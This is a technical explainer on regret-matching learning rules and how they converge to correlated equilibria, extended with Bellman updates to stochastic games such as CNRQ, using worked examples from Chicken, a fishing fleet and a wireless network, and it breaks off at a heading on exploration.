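Let $R_t(j,k)$ be this number if it is positive, and zero otherwise. If the player's last action was $j$, in the next round it switches to each other action $k$ with probability $R_t(j,k)/\mu$, and otherwise plays $j$ again. The constant $\mu$ is large enough that the player always has some chance of repeating $j$.

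In four rounds of Chicken, one driver yields, dares, yields and dares, while the other yields, dares, dares and yields. The first driver's payoffs are 6, 0, 2 and 7. Daring instead of yielding would have gained 1 in the first round and lost 2 in the third, so the average regret for not daring is $(1-2)/4=-0.25$. Yielding instead of daring would have gained 2 in the second round and lost 1 in the fourth, so the average regret for not yielding is $(2-1)/4=0.25$. The driver dared in the last round, so with $\mu=2.5$ the driver next yields with probability $0.25/2.5=0.1$ and dares again with probability 0.9. If the driver had the same regrets but had just yielded, the driver would certainly yield again, because the regret for not daring is negative.

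The rule requires a player with $m$ actions to store only $m(m-1)$ regrets and the number of rounds so far. It gives each action that would have done better than the last one a probability proportional to how much better it would have done, so the player doesn't have to look for the best action.

The theorem requires that players have some chance of repeating an action. Suppose two players each earn 1 if they choose the same one of two actions and 0 otherwise, and they start with different actions. Each regrets not having chosen the other action. If regret always made them switch, both would switch every round and never match. Hart and Mas-Colell use this example to show that the theorem can fail without the chance of repeating, which they call friction. With friction, one player eventually switches while the other repeats, so their actions match.

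### Estimating the missing payoffs

With own-payoff feedback, a driver can't compute these regrets. The modified rule replaces $D_t(j,k)$ with an estimate that uses only the payoffs the player received:

$$C_t(j,k)=\frac1t\left[\sum_{\tau\le t:\,a_i^\tau=k}\frac{p_\tau(j)}{p_\tau(k)}\,u_i(a^\tau)-\sum_{\tau\le t:\,a_i^\tau=j}u_i(a^\tau)\right].$$

Here $p_\tau(j)$ is the probability that the player's own rule assigned to $j$ in round $\tau$, so the player knows it. The second sum is what the player earned when it played $j$. The first sum estimates what $k$ would have earned in those rounds, from the player's payoffs in the rounds when it played $k$.

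The ratio corrects for how often the player chose each action. To see why it is the right correction, fix everything that happened before round $\tau$ and suppose the others are about to play $a_{-i}$. The player chooses $k$ with probability $p_\tau(k)$ and $j$ with probability $p_\tau(j)$, so the expected contribution of this round to the bracket is

$$p_\tau(k)\,\frac{p_\tau(j)}{p_\tau(k)}\,u_i(k,a_{-i})-p_\tau(j)\,u_i(j,a_{-i})=p_\tau(j)\big[u_i(k,a_{-i})-u_i(j,a_{-i})\big].$$

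The true regret from this round is $u_i(k,a_{-i})-u_i(j,a_{-i})$ if the player chooses $j$, and zero if it doesn't. This has the same expected value as the estimate, so the estimate is unbiased. The argument requires the others' choice in round $\tau$ to be independent of the player's own random draw in that round, but they can otherwise choose in any way.

Suppose a driver yields with probability 0.9 against someone who yields. In one round out of ten, the driver dares, earns 7, and multiplies that payoff by 9 to get 63, an average of 6.3 per round. In the other nine, the driver yields and subtracts 6, an average of 5.4 per round. The difference of 0.9 is the gain of 1 from daring times the driver's probability of yielding.

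If the driver tossed a fair coin in each of the four rounds, both probabilities were always 1/2 and every ratio is 1. The driver earned $0+7$ from daring and $6+2$ from yielding. The estimated regret for not daring is $(7-8)/4=-0.25$, and for not yielding it is $(8-7)/4=+0.25$.

These estimates match the true regrets only because the other driver happened to yield once and dare once against each of this driver's actions. If the other driver had instead yielded in rounds one and three and dared in rounds two and four, the payoffs would have been 6, 0, 6 and 0. The estimated regret for not daring would then have been $-3$, while the true one would have been $+0.5$. Four rounds are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the errors cancel only over a long history.

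### Why the player must keep exploring

The estimate divides by $p_\tau(k)$, so it is undefined if that probability is zero. The player also stops learning about the action. A driver who has stopped daring receives no payoffs from daring, and so can't find out that the other driver has started to yield every time. Regret matching with visible actions often gives an action probability zero and still works.

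The procedure for own-payoff feedback therefore mixes in a little uniform randomisation. If the last action was $j$, the player chooses each other action $k$ with probability

$$p_{t+1}(k)=(1-\delta_t)\,\min\left\{\frac{C_t^+(j,k)}{\mu},\ \frac{1}{m-1}\right\}+\frac{\delta_t}{m},$$

where $C_t^+$ is the positive part of the estimate, and plays $j$ with the remaining probability. The cap of $1/(m-1)$ is there because an estimated regret, unlike a true one, can be larger than any difference between payoffs in the game. Every action now has a probability of at least $\delta_t/m$.

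Exploration has a cost, since it makes players choose actions they have reason to avoid. If $\delta_t$ stayed at a fixed small value, play would approach only approximate correlated equilibria. If it fell too quickly, the ratios in the estimate would grow too fast for the errors to cancel. The procedure uses

$$\delta_t=\frac{\delta}{t^{\gamma}},\qquad 0<\delta<1,\quad 0<\gamma<\tfrac14.$$

The exploration probability falls slowly. With $\delta=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.2$, it is 0.2 in the first round and 0.02 after 100,000 rounds. Players explore infinitely often, but the share of rounds they spend exploring goes to zero. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that if every player follows this procedure, the frequencies of joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria with probability one.

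### Why the regrets vanish

As the first section explained, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria exactly when every player's regrets vanish. So it is enough to show that any given player's regrets vanish.

The proof is easiest for a close relative of regret matching, still with visible actions. The average regrets $D_t(j,k)$ are the coordinates of a point, which the player wants to move into the region where no coordinate is positive. Blackwell's approachability theorem of 1956 gives a condition under which a player can do this for any convex region, whatever the opponents do. The condition uses the plane that passes through the region's nearest point to the average, at right angles to the line between the two. Whenever the average lies outside the region, the player must be able to randomise so that the expected next outcome is on the region's side of this plane.

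To meet this condition, the player chooses its probabilities $q$ so that for every action $j$

$$\sum_{k}q(k)\,R_t(k,j)=q(j)\sum_{k}R_t(j,k).$$

One can read this as a balance of flows. If probability moved between actions in proportion to regret, as much would flow into each action as out of it. In Chicken, suppose a driver's regret is 0.25 for not yielding and 0.05 for not daring. Balance requires $0.25\,q(\text{dare})=0.05\,q(\text{yield})$, so the driver yields with probability 5/6.

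Let $A_{t+1}(j,k)$ be the regret from round $t+1$ alone, and let $\rho_t$ be the sum of the squares of all the $R_t(j,k)$, which is the squared distance to the target region. Multiplying out the squares gives

$$(t+1)^2\rho_{t+1}\ \le\ t^2\rho_t+2t\sum_{j\neq k}R_t(j,k)\,A_{t+1}(j,k)+K,$$

where $K$ is a constant that depends on the size of the payoffs. The middle term has an expected value of zero. In Chicken it has two parts. The first is $0.05\times q(\text{yield})$ times the gain from daring instead of yielding, and the second is $0.25\times q(\text{dare})$ times the gain from yielding instead of daring. The two gains are equal and opposite, and balance makes their weights equal, so they cancel whatever the other driver does. With more actions, the same cancellation happens for each action's payoff separately.

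The expected value of $t^2\rho_t$ therefore grows by at most $K$ per round, so $\rho_t$ is at most about $K/t$ and the regrets shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that no rule can guarantee a faster rate, because averages fluctuate by this much even when the opponents randomise in the same way every round.

Regret matching doesn't balance the flows in each round, since the player's probabilities depend on its last action. Hart and Mas-Colell therefore analyze blocks of rounds that are long but still short compared with the history before them. Within a block the average regrets hardly change, so the switching probabilities hardly change either, and the player's action behaves almost like a Markov chain with fixed switching probabilities. After many steps of such a chain, one more step makes little difference to the probability of being at each action. This part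 of the proof needs friction, because it relies on the chain having some chance of standing still at every step. The flows are then nearly in balance, and the middle term is nearly zero over the whole block.

Own-payoff feedback adds two errors to this argument. Exploration disturbs the balance by an amount proportional to $\delta_t$, and the estimated regrets are noisier than the true ones. An estimate from one round can be as large as a multiple of $1/\delta_t$, although such large values occur rarely, and its variance is also of the order of $1/\delta_t$. For the version with balanced flows, the recursion then gives a squared distance of the order of

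$$\delta_t+\frac{1}{t\,\delta_t}.$$

Both terms vanish if exploration fades more slowly than $1/t$. The actual procedure limits $\gamma$ more strictly so that the block argument works, which also requires the switching probabilities to change slowly even though they depend on noisy estimates.

### The same argument in continuous time

Let $z_t$ be the list of frequencies with which the players have used each joint action. After one more round it changes by

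$$z_{t+1}-z_t=\frac{1}{t+1}\,(e_{t+1}-z_t),$$

where $e_{t+1}$ has a 1 for the joint action just played and 0 elsewhere. This is a running average, and so a case of stochastic approximation. The usual way to analyse such a process is to average out the noise and study the smooth path that remains, on a clock that advances by $1/t$ in round $t$. On this clock, going from round 1,000 to round 10,000 takes as long as going from round 100 to round 1,000.

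Normally the smooth path solves a differential equation, which gives one direction of movement at every point. That isn't possible here, because one player's rule determines only that player's probabilities. The others might do anything. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin (2005), in *Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions*, extended the theory to this situation by replacing the equation with a differential inclusion, which gives a set of possible directions at every point. For the rule with balanced flows, it is

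$$\dot z\in q(z)\times Y-z,$$

where $q(z)$ contains the player's balanced probabilities at $z$ and $Y$ is the set of all probability distributions over the others' actions. Where the player has no positive regret, $q(z)$ allows any choice at all.

Let $P$ be the sum of the player's squared positive regrets at $z$. The regrets are linear in $z$, so they move toward the expected regrets of the current round at a rate equal to the difference. Balance again removes the contribution of the current round, which leaves $\dot P=-2P$. So $P$ falls exponentially along every path that the inclusion allows. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin show in *Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions, Part II* that the random process must then approach the same region as the smooth paths, where no regret is positive. If all players follow the rule, the frequencies approach the set of correlated equilibria.

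The continuous-time analysis extends easily to players who see only their own payoffs. Given the past, their estimated regrets have the same expected values as the true ones, so they lead to the same differential inclusion apart from a small term for exploration. This is why proofs for games with several states can build on the continuous-time version. However, the analysis does not cover the original regret matching procedure. Benaïm and colleagues note that this procedure depends on the last action as well as the average regrets, and that its continuous-time counterpart is a second-order differential equation.

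The point $z$ has to describe joint actions. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Regret-Based Continuous-Time Dynamics*, contrast this with models that follow each player's own frequencies separately. If two drivers each yield half the time, their separate frequencies are the same whether they take turns daring or yield together and crash together. Neither driver has any regret in the first case, while both regret everything they did in the second.

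### What converges

Under regret matching, the frequencies of play can approach the set of correlated equilibria without converging to any one equilibrium, and there are many equilibria to which they cannot converge. Suppose that the frequencies in Chicken converged to those of the 1/3 device from the first section. Both obedience conditions hold strictly there, so from some round onward neither driver would have a positive regret, and neither would switch again. They would then repeat a single joint action, and the frequencies would move away from the device toward that action.

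If both players keep yielding, the share of mutual yielding grows until they regret not daring, and they start changing their actions again. If one keeps daring while the other yields, neither ever comes to regret it, and they stay in that Nash equilibrium forever. Hart and Mas-Colell show that in any game, the frequencies of play either converge to a Nash equilibrium without randomisation or leave the set of correlated equilibria again and again, by ever smaller distances. In the own-payoff version, exploration prevents play from freezing completely, but the theorem for that version doesn't guarantee convergence to a point either. Separate learners need an additional mechanism to settle on one equilibrium.

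Even if the frequencies converge to a point, the players' behaviour need not settle. Talebi (2013), in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, simulated regret matching in Matching Pennies, where two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. The only correlated equilibrium is for both to randomise evenly and independently. The frequencies over all rounds played approached this equilibrium, but those over a moving window of 200 rounds remained unstable. This is expected under regret matching, because the probability of switching actions is proportional to regret. As the regrets shrink, the players repeat each action for longer, so a window of 200 rounds may contain only a few long runs.

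The players' actions are correlated only over the record as a whole, because in each round the players randomise independently, given what has happened so far. If somebody drew a round at random from the record and recommended to each player the action they took in it, the recommendations would be close to a correlated equilibrium, but the players themselves do not follow such recommendations in any given round.

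Finally, the theorem assumes that everyone uses the rule. If only one player does, an opponent who knows this can keep that player's regrets positive. *General procedures leading to correlated equilibria* (Cahn, 2004) proves that, for regret matching with visible actions, the player's regrets still vanish when opponents use other rules, provided the effect of any one of the player's actions on their later behaviour shrinks to zero as the game goes on. Opponents who use regret matching satisfy this condition because round $t$ changes their average regrets by only about $1/t$. The condition fails for an opponent who copies the player's previous action, because each action determines the opponent's next one no matter how long the game has run.

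The balanced version protects a player against any opponent, but the player has to solve a system of linear equations in every round. It also limits only that player's own regret. If the other driver keeps making choices they would regret, the record of play is not a correlated equilibrium, however carefully the first driver has learned.

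## How does a Bellman update extend this to games with states?

Regret matching compares the payoffs from different actions, but when actions also change the state, those payoffs leave out the effect of that change. Suppose a single fleet fishes the waters. Light fishing earns 3 per season. Hard fishing earns 5, but the fleet then spends a season in harbour earning nothing. If the captain keeps separate regrets for each state and computes them from each season's earnings, every season of light fishing adds 2 to the regret for not fishing hard, and hard fishing never adds any. The fleet therefore fishes hard whenever it can, for a discounted return of $5/(1-0.81)=26.3$, although fishing lightly every season would return 30.

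The captain can't fix this by comparing whole policies in hindsight, because many of the seasons in that comparison never took place. But a stationary correlated equilibrium requires only that no agent gains by deviating for a single stage. So the agent only needs to compare how well another action would have done this time, if play had then continued as usual. To do this, it needs an estimate of the value of continuing as usual.

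For each state $s$, let the agent keep an estimate $v(s)$ of its expected discounted return from $s$ onward. After a stage that starts in $s$, pays $r$ and ends in $s'$, the agent uses

$$u=r+\gamma\,v(s')$$

as its payoff, where $\gamma$ is again the discount factor. It then runs a separate regret rule for each state with these payoffs.

This corrects the captain's mistake even after years of hard fishing, when the estimates are about 26.3 for plentiful fish and 23.7 for harbour. Hard fishing is then worth $5+0.9\times 23.7=26.3$ and light fishing $3+0.9\times 26.3=26.7$, so the captain begins to regret hard fishing. As the fleet switches to light fishing, the estimates rise toward 30 and 27, and its advantage over hard fishing grows from 0.4 to 0.7.

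### The loop with own payoffs

To use this with own-payoff feedback, we can put $u$ into Hart and Mas-Colell's estimated regrets from the previous section. The agent has $m$ actions, and $C_s(j,k)$ is its estimated regret in state $s$ for not having played $k$ when it played $j$.

```
Start: for every state s, set v(s) = 0 and C_s(j,k) = 0,
       and give all m actions equal probability p_s.

Observe the state s. Then repeat:

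  1. Draw an action a from p_s and play it.
  2. Observe the reward r and the next state s'.
  3. Compute the payoff:       u = r + γ v(s')
  4. Correct the value:        v(s) ← v(s) + α [u − v(s)]
  5. Correct the regrets, for every pair j ≠ k:
         x =  u p_s(j) / p_s(k)   if a = k
         x = −u                   if a = j
         x =  0                   otherwise
         C_s(j,k) ← C_s(j,k) + η [x − C_s(j,k)]
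  6. Revise the probabilities, for every k ≠ a:
         p_s(k) = (1−δ) min{ max(C_s(a,k), 0)/μ , 1/(m−1) } + δ/m
     and give a the remaining probability.
  7. Set s ← s'.
```

The step sizes $\alpha$ and $\eta$ and the exploration probability $\delta$ shrink as the agent revisits the state. If $\eta$ is one over the number of visits, $C_s(j,k)$ is a plain average, as in the one-state procedure. The agent never uses the others' actions or rewards. With two actions, it stores for each state only a value, two regrets and two probabilities.

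Consider one step in the Chicken game with a costly crash. A driver in state $G$ has $v(G)=48$ and dares. The reward is 7 and the next state is again $G$, so the payoff is

$$u=7+0.9\times 48=50.2.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, the value estimate moves from 48 to $48+0.1\times 2.2=48.22$.

Suppose the driver had a probability of 0.2 of daring and 0.8 of yielding. The regret sample for not daring is then $50.2\times 0.8/0.2=200.8$, and the sample for not yielding is $-50.2$. These numbers are huge compared with the real differences between the actions, because both include the driver's future in $G$, which is worth about the same whichever action the driver picks. The driver can remove most of this noise by using $u-v(s)$ in place of $u$ in step 5, with the value from before the correction. Subtracting a number fixed before the draw doesn't change the expected regret, since

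$$p_s(k)\,\frac{p_s(j)}{p_s(k)}\,v(s)-p_s(j)\,v(s)=0.$$

The samples are then $2.2\times 4=8.8$ and $-2.2$. The same difference of 2.2 corrects both the value and the regrets.

Suppose the driver's regret was 0.5 for not daring and 0.4 for not yielding, with $\eta=0.2$, $\mu=3$ and $\delta=0.1$. The first rises to $0.5+0.2\times(8.8-0.5)=2.16$, and the second falls to $0.4+0.2\times(-2.2-0.4)=-0.12$. Since the driver has just dared and the regret for not yielding is negative, the driver will dare again on the next visit to $G$ with probability 0.95, and yield with probability 0.05 because of exploration.

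If the other driver had dared too, the reward would have been 0 and the next state $B$. With $v(B)=43.2$, the payoff would have been 38.88, which is 9.12 below the driver's estimate for $G$. The stage in the garage accounts for 4.32 of this shortfall, and a rule that used only immediate payoffs would have left out that part.

### What would happen if one part stood still?

We can see why the loop might work by first holding the value estimates fixed. Each state then has its own auxiliary one-stage game, as described earlier, which the agents play repeatedly with the fixed estimates as future payoffs. Randomness in the next state only adds noise that averages out. If the agents keep returning to every state, we can expect the frequencies of joint actions in each state to approach the correlated equilibria of that state's game, as they do in a one-state game.

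Next, suppose the joint policy $\pi$ is fixed and only the values change. Step 4 is then a Bellman update for the value of following $\pi$, and the estimates approach the correct values $V_i^{\pi}$, as in single-agent Q-learning. If the policy and the values both stop changing, the joint policy is a correlated equilibrium in every state for the values that the policy itself produces, which is the definition of a stationary CE.

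In the actual loop, the values and regrets change together, so the agent's regrets still contain payoffs that it computed from old values. The values can also follow a temporary pattern of play too closely. For example, suppose that one driver dares and the other yields for a long time, and then they swap roles for equally long. Over the whole record, each driver averages 4.5 per stage in $G$, so the value of $G$ is 45. If a driver's estimate moves quickly, it climbs toward 70 while that driver dares and falls toward 20 while that driver yields. The estimated future loss from a crash, which is $0.09\,v(G)$ when $v(B)=0.9\,v(G)$, then swings between 6.3 and 1.8, compared with 4.05 for the whole record. Updating the values in smaller steps than the regrets would smooth out these swings.

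That is a reason to design the loop with two speeds, but it doesn't prove that the loop works. The loop combines two published rules, Hart and Mas-Colell's own-payoff procedure and the Bellman update for the value of current play, and no theorem shows that the combination converges.

### Proved rules that use only own payoffs

For general discounted games, the closest proved result is for CCE and uses the own-payoff algorithm of Yorulmaz and colleagues. Agents repeatedly play a truncated game from the start, keeping their policies fixed for a block of episodes. Each agent estimates the Q-value of an action in a given state by averaging the total cost it incurred after taking that action there, instead of using a running Bellman update. After each block, the agent shifts some probability toward the actions with lower estimated costs.

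Because the policies don't change within a block, the averages estimate fixed quantities. They also use complete remaining returns, so an error in the estimate for one state doesn't carry over to another. However, the method requires all agents to start and end their blocks together, and every state to occur with at least some minimum probability whenever all of them explore.

Yorulmaz and colleagues also use different speeds, but they vary them across the stages of an episode, taking smaller policy steps at early stages and larger ones at late stages. Changing early behaviour alters how often the agents reach each later situation, so slow early changes give the later policies time to adapt.

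Other proofs use the structure of special games. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) presents a rule in which each agent learns from its own payoffs with two sets of estimates, one fast and one slow. If all agents follow it, they reach approximate Nash equilibria, with an error proportional to the exploration rate, in two-agent zero-sum games and in games where any number of agents share the same reward. Chicken and the fishing game with two fleets belong to neither class.

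### Regret learning inside Q-learning

If agents can see each other's actions, they can learn Q-values for joint actions and look up what an alternative action would have been worth. In *Correlated and No-Regret Learning in Markov Games*, Greenwald, Hall and Gondek introduced a family of algorithms that learn Q-values and equilibrium behaviour together, and tested them on standard Markov games. Hakami and Dehghan describe one of these no-regret Q-learning algorithms, QnR, as two nested loops.

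In the outer loop, the agents play one stage of the real game, and each updates the frequencies of joint actions in the current state. Each agent then values the next state at the average of its own Q-values there, weighted by these frequencies, and uses this value to correct its Q-value for the joint action just played. Before the next real stage, the agents run an inner loop, in which they play many rounds of a virtual one-state game with their current Q-values as payoffs. They use regret matching until their regrets are close to zero. Each agent then draws its next real action from its average behaviour in the virtual game, with a little exploration.

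The nesting gives the regrets time to settle before the values change again. But the agents have to pause the real game and synchronise a second, virtual one. With 1,000 virtual rounds per stage, 10,000 real stages would require ten million virtual rounds, and the agents would have to exchange their virtual moves in each one. In principle, the inner loop should run forever before each outer step. Hakami and Dehghan report that no convergence analysis of QnR existed.

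The final draw can also lose some of the correlation from the virtual game, because each agent keeps an average of only its own virtual behaviour. Suppose two virtual drivers take turns daring. They never crash, and each dares half the time. If the real drivers then draw independently from those averages, they crash a quarter of the time.

### One loop at three speeds

Hakami and Dehghan replaced the nested loops with a single loop that updates the regrets in larger steps than the Q-values. The Q-values barely move while the regrets settle, so the agents don't need a virtual game. Their algorithm, constrained no-regret Q-learning (CNRQ), also handles limits on a long-run quantity, such as a transmitter's average power.

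Suppose agent $i$ incurs a cost $c_i(s,a)$ at each stage and must keep its long-run cost at or below $D_i$. It puts a price $\lambda_i\ge 0$, called a Lagrange multiplier, on exceeding the limit, and replaces its reward with

$$\ell_i=r_i(s,a)-\lambda_i\,[c_i(s,a)-D_i].$$

After the agents play $a$ in state $s$ and observe the next state $s'$, each of them makes four corrections. It first moves its record of joint play in $s$ toward $a$:

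$$\pi(\cdot\mid s)\leftarrow\pi(\cdot\mid s)+\eta\,\big[e_a-\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big],$$

where $e_a$ puts all its weight on $a$. It then corrects one Q-value, using the recorded play to value the next state:

$$Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow Q_i(s,a)+\alpha\Big[(1-\gamma)\,\ell_i+\gamma\sum_b\pi(b\mid s')\,Q_i(s',b)-Q_i(s,a)\Big].$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ puts the Q-values on the scale of a single stage's payoff, so a discounted return of 50 in Chicken becomes 5. The agent then adjusts the price:

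$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\lambda_i+\beta\,\big[c_i(s,a)-D_i\big],$$

resetting it to zero if it turns negative and to a fixed maximum if it goes above that. Finally, for every pair of actions $j$ and $k$, the agent corrects the regrets for state $s$:

$$R_{i,s}(j,k)\leftarrow R_{i,s}(j,k)+\eta\Big[\mathbf 1\{a_i=j\}\big(Q_i(s,(k,a_{-i}))-Q_i(s,(j,a_{-i}))\big)-R_{i,s}(j,k)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbf 1\{a_i=j\}$ is 1 if the agent played $j$ and 0 otherwise. To choose its next action, the agent finds the probabilities that balance the flows of regret, as in the previous section, and mixes in a small fixed amount of uniform exploration.

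The steps shrink at different rates, so that $\alpha/\eta$ and $\beta/\alpha$ both tend to zero. One could take $\eta=n^{-0.6}$, $\alpha=n^{-0.8}$ and $\beta=n^{-1}$, where $n$ counts visits to the state for the regrets and the record of play, the times the agents have played that joint action there for the Q-values, and stages for the price. When each counter reaches 10,000, the steps are about 0.004, 0.0006 and 0.0001. With a step of 0.004, the record of play mostly reflects the last few hundred visits to the state rather than weighting the whole history equally.

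The first and last corrections require the agent to observe the others' actions, so CNRQ doesn't work with own-payoff feedback, although it is still uncoupled. The extra information makes the regrets much less noisy. In the worked step above, a driver who sees the other yield can compare the joint actions directly. With $v(G)=48$, mutual yielding would have been worth 49.2 instead of the 50.2 from daring. Before the rescaling by $1-\gamma$, the regret samples are therefore $-1$ for not yielding and 0 for not daring. With only their own payoffs, the driver had to use $-2.2$ and 8.8.

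The drawback is that the driver has to keep the larger table of joint actions. Hakami and Dehghan prove that the record of play under CNRQ approaches a small neighbourhood of the set of stationary correlated equilibria, but not necessarily the set itself, because exploration never stops.

### CNRQ in a simulated wireless network

Hakami and Dehghan simulated CNRQ in a network with one large cell and four small ones that share its frequencies. In the uplink scenario, one device in each small cell chooses at every stage whether to transmit at 1 mW or stay silent. The state is whether a user of the large cell, who transmits at 5 mW, is occupying the channel. A device's reward is its data rate, which falls when others transmit, and its average power must not exceed 0.75 mW.

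The multiplier penalizes power use. It rises by $0.25\beta$ whenever the device transmits and falls by $0.75\beta$ whenever the device is silent. While the multiplier stays between its bounds, these changes cancel if the device transmits three quarters of the time.

In the downlink scenario, the four small base stations each choose a transmit power of 0, 10 or 100 mW, while the large cell's station transmits at 500 mW. The state is the number of packets in the large station's buffer, where 5.5 new packets arrive per millisecond on average. Interference from the small stations slows the large station's transmissions, so its buffer fills up. The small stations' objective is a high data rate, but they must keep the average buffer length at or below 10 packets.

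The baselines were two versions of correlated Q-learning (CE-Q), which solves for a correlated equilibrium at every step. In the centralised version, one controller picks the equilibrium that maximises the agents' total value. In the semi-distributed version, each agent solves for an equilibrium itself, so agents may pick different ones. Hakami and Dehghan added multipliers to both versions to handle the limits.

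| Scenario | Total data rate | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Uplink | CNRQ beat semi-distributed CE-Q but not centralised CE-Q | All three methods met the power limit in the long run |
| Downlink | Semi-distributed CE-Q was slightly ahead | CNRQ and centralised CE-Q met the buffer limit; semi-distributed CE-Q exceeded it by a wide margin |

The downlink pattern held when Hakami and Dehghan varied the traffic from 4.5 to 8.5 packets per millisecond. Semi-distributed CE-Q exceeded the buffer limit throughout this range, so its higher data rate isn't a fair advantage.

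The uplink scenario is a weak test of the Bellman update. The small-cell devices don't affect when the large cell's user transmits, so the value of the next state adds the same amount to both of a device's options. Without the power limit, transmitting would be better whatever the others did, because a silent device has a data rate of zero. The only equilibrium would then be for all four devices to transmit, which is a poor outcome. On an otherwise idle channel, the listed signal strengths give the four a total of less than 5 Mbit/s, compared with more than 20 Mbit/s for a device that has the channel to itself. The scenario therefore mainly tests regret learning and the multiplier.

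The downlink scenario is more informative, because a station's power changes the buffer that all the stations face later. But the buffer doesn't enter the small stations' data rates directly, so it affects those stations only through the limit.

The simulations also don't show directly that play reached a correlated equilibrium. Hakami and Dehghan tracked data rates, power, buffer length and how often each transmitter used a given power level, but they didn't plot regrets or the frequencies of joint actions. Knowing how often each transmitter used each power level isn't enough to tell whether any transmitter has regrets (see the previous section).

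### Which value should the agent carry back?

CE-Q and CNRQ also differ in the value they assign to the next state. CNRQ and the own-payoff loop use the value of the agents' current joint policy in that state. CE-Q computes an equilibrium for that state from the current Q-values and uses the equilibrium's value, whether or not the agents have been playing it.

If the update carries back an equilibrium value, an agent can plan for good play before anyone has learned it. But the agent needs the other agents' Q-values to compute the equilibrium, and there may be several equilibria to choose from. In Chicken with a large crash penalty, $G$ is worth 70 to a driver in the equilibrium where that driver always dares and the other yields, 20 when the roles are reversed, and 50 under the 1/3 device.

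If each driver assumes the equilibrium that favours them, both value $G$ at 70. These values can't both be right, because the drivers together earn at most 12 per stage, or 120 in discounted terms. The mistake also affects their behaviour, because both overestimate how much they would lose from a crash. A device that recommends mutual yielding with probability 0.8, and each lopsided outcome with probability 0.1, would then appear to satisfy the obedience condition, since $0.8\le 0.1\times(2+0.09\times 70)=0.83$. But $G$ is worth 57 under this device, so the right-hand side is 0.71 and a driver told to yield should dare.

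Ordinary Q-learning uses a third option, the value of the agent's own best action in the next state. This avoids the choice between equilibria, but it ignores what an agent can learn from a recommendation. Under the 1/3 device, the other driver yields two thirds of the time. A driver who considers only fixed actions does best by always yielding and values $G$ at 46.7, but a driver who obeys the device gets 50.

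Evaluating the current joint policy avoids these problems. A fixed joint policy has exactly one correct value, and an agent can estimate it without knowing the others' rewards or agreeing with them on an equilibrium. D'Andrea and Light prove a related result for a coarse form of regret, in which an agent compares its play in each state with a single fixed action and assumes that everyone will follow the current joint policy afterward. With $N$ agents, the total average regret differs from the regret computed with estimated values by at most $2N$ times the average estimation error. So if the agents' value estimates are accurate on average, they can keep the total average regret low by keeping their estimated regret low in each state.

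The drawback is that the values also reflect everyone's current mistakes. If both drivers start by tossing fair coins in $G$, they crash a quarter of the time and the correct value of $G$ is only 30.6. The loss from a stage in the garage then seems to be 2.8, compared with 4.5 under the 1/3 device, so at first the drivers have less reason to avoid a crash. As they learn to crash less often, the value of $G$ rises and so does the loss from a crash.

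## What must hold for such updates to converge?

CNRQ and the own-payoff loop both correct several estimates at once from noisy samples, so a proof that either converges has to use stochastic approximation, which requires a few conditions. A designer can meet most of them by choosing suitable step sizes and exploration rates, but one depends on the game, and CNRQ's proof has a problem with that condition.

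### Step sizes

The usual requirement on the step sizes $\alpha_n$ is

$$\sum_n\alpha_n=\infty,\qquad \sum_n\alpha_n^2<\infty.$$

The first half lets an estimate move as far as it needs to. Suppose a driver starts with $v(G)=0$, the correct value is 50, and there is no noise. With steps of $1/n^2$ from $n=2$ onward, successive corrections multiply the error by 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on. The product of these factors is 1/2, so the estimate never gets past 25.

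The second half makes the noise die out. Suppose one driver always yields and the other yields or dares with equal probability, so the first driver's payoff is either 6 or 2. With a constant step of 0.1, the estimate keeps fluctuating around the true mean of 4, with a standard deviation of about 0.46. A smaller constant step reduces these fluctuations but doesn't end them.

Robbins and Monro proved in 1951 that the expected squared error vanishes under conditions like these, and Blum proved in 1954 that the estimates converge with probability one, as *Bias and Extrapolation in Markovian Linear Stochastic Approximation with Constant Stepsizes* (2022) recounts. According to *Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Approximation* (2026), the expected squared error vanishes if the steps shrink to zero and have an infinite sum, even if the sum of their squares is also infinite. Requiring the squares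 to have a finite sum ensures that a single run settles down instead of making rare excursions forever, but this requirement is stricter than necessary. *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation with Differential Inclusions* (Perkins and Leslie, 2011) requires only the cubes of the steps to have a finite sum if the fourth moments of the noise are bounded, which allows steps as large as $n^{-0.4}$.

### Noise

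The error in each sample must have zero mean, given everything that happened before. A bias doesn't average out, and repeated Bellman updates compound it. If a captain overstates every season's takings by 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the value estimates end up too high by $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$.

The errors must also have bounded variance. Under this condition and the two on step sizes, a running average of the errors goes to zero with probability one, by a 1973 lemma of Poljak and Tsypkin that Ozdaglar and colleagues use. Without bounded variance, averaging can fail to reduce the errors at all. For example, if they follow a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, the average of a million errors is as widely spread as a single one. *Revisiting Stochastic Approximation and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) replaces bounded variance with a weaker condition,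 a generalised law of large numbers, which covers some errors without a finite variance.

The estimated regrets of an own-payoff learner can make convergence difficult. Calculating them involves dividing by the probability of an action, which may become very small, so the estimates can become very large even though rewards in a finite game are bounded.

### Bounded estimates

The estimates must stay within some fixed bounds. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a critical prerequisite that is often hard to prove.

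For ordinary Bellman updates, discounting keeps the value estimates bounded. In Chicken with a costly crash, rewards lie between 0 and 7. If the estimates start between 0 and 70, no sample can exceed $7+0.9\times 70=70$, and each correction moves an estimate only part of the way toward a sample, so the estimates stay in that range. Without discounting, the estimate for a driver who stays in $G$ and earns 5 per stage would rise by $5\alpha_n$ at every stage, on average. Since the step sizes sum to infinity, the estimate would grow without bound.

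CNRQ needs a separate cap on the penalty weight it puts on exceeding the cost limit. Without the cap, this weight would keep rising if an agent had no way to meet its limit. Bounding the weight also keeps the Q-values bounded.

### Visits and exploration

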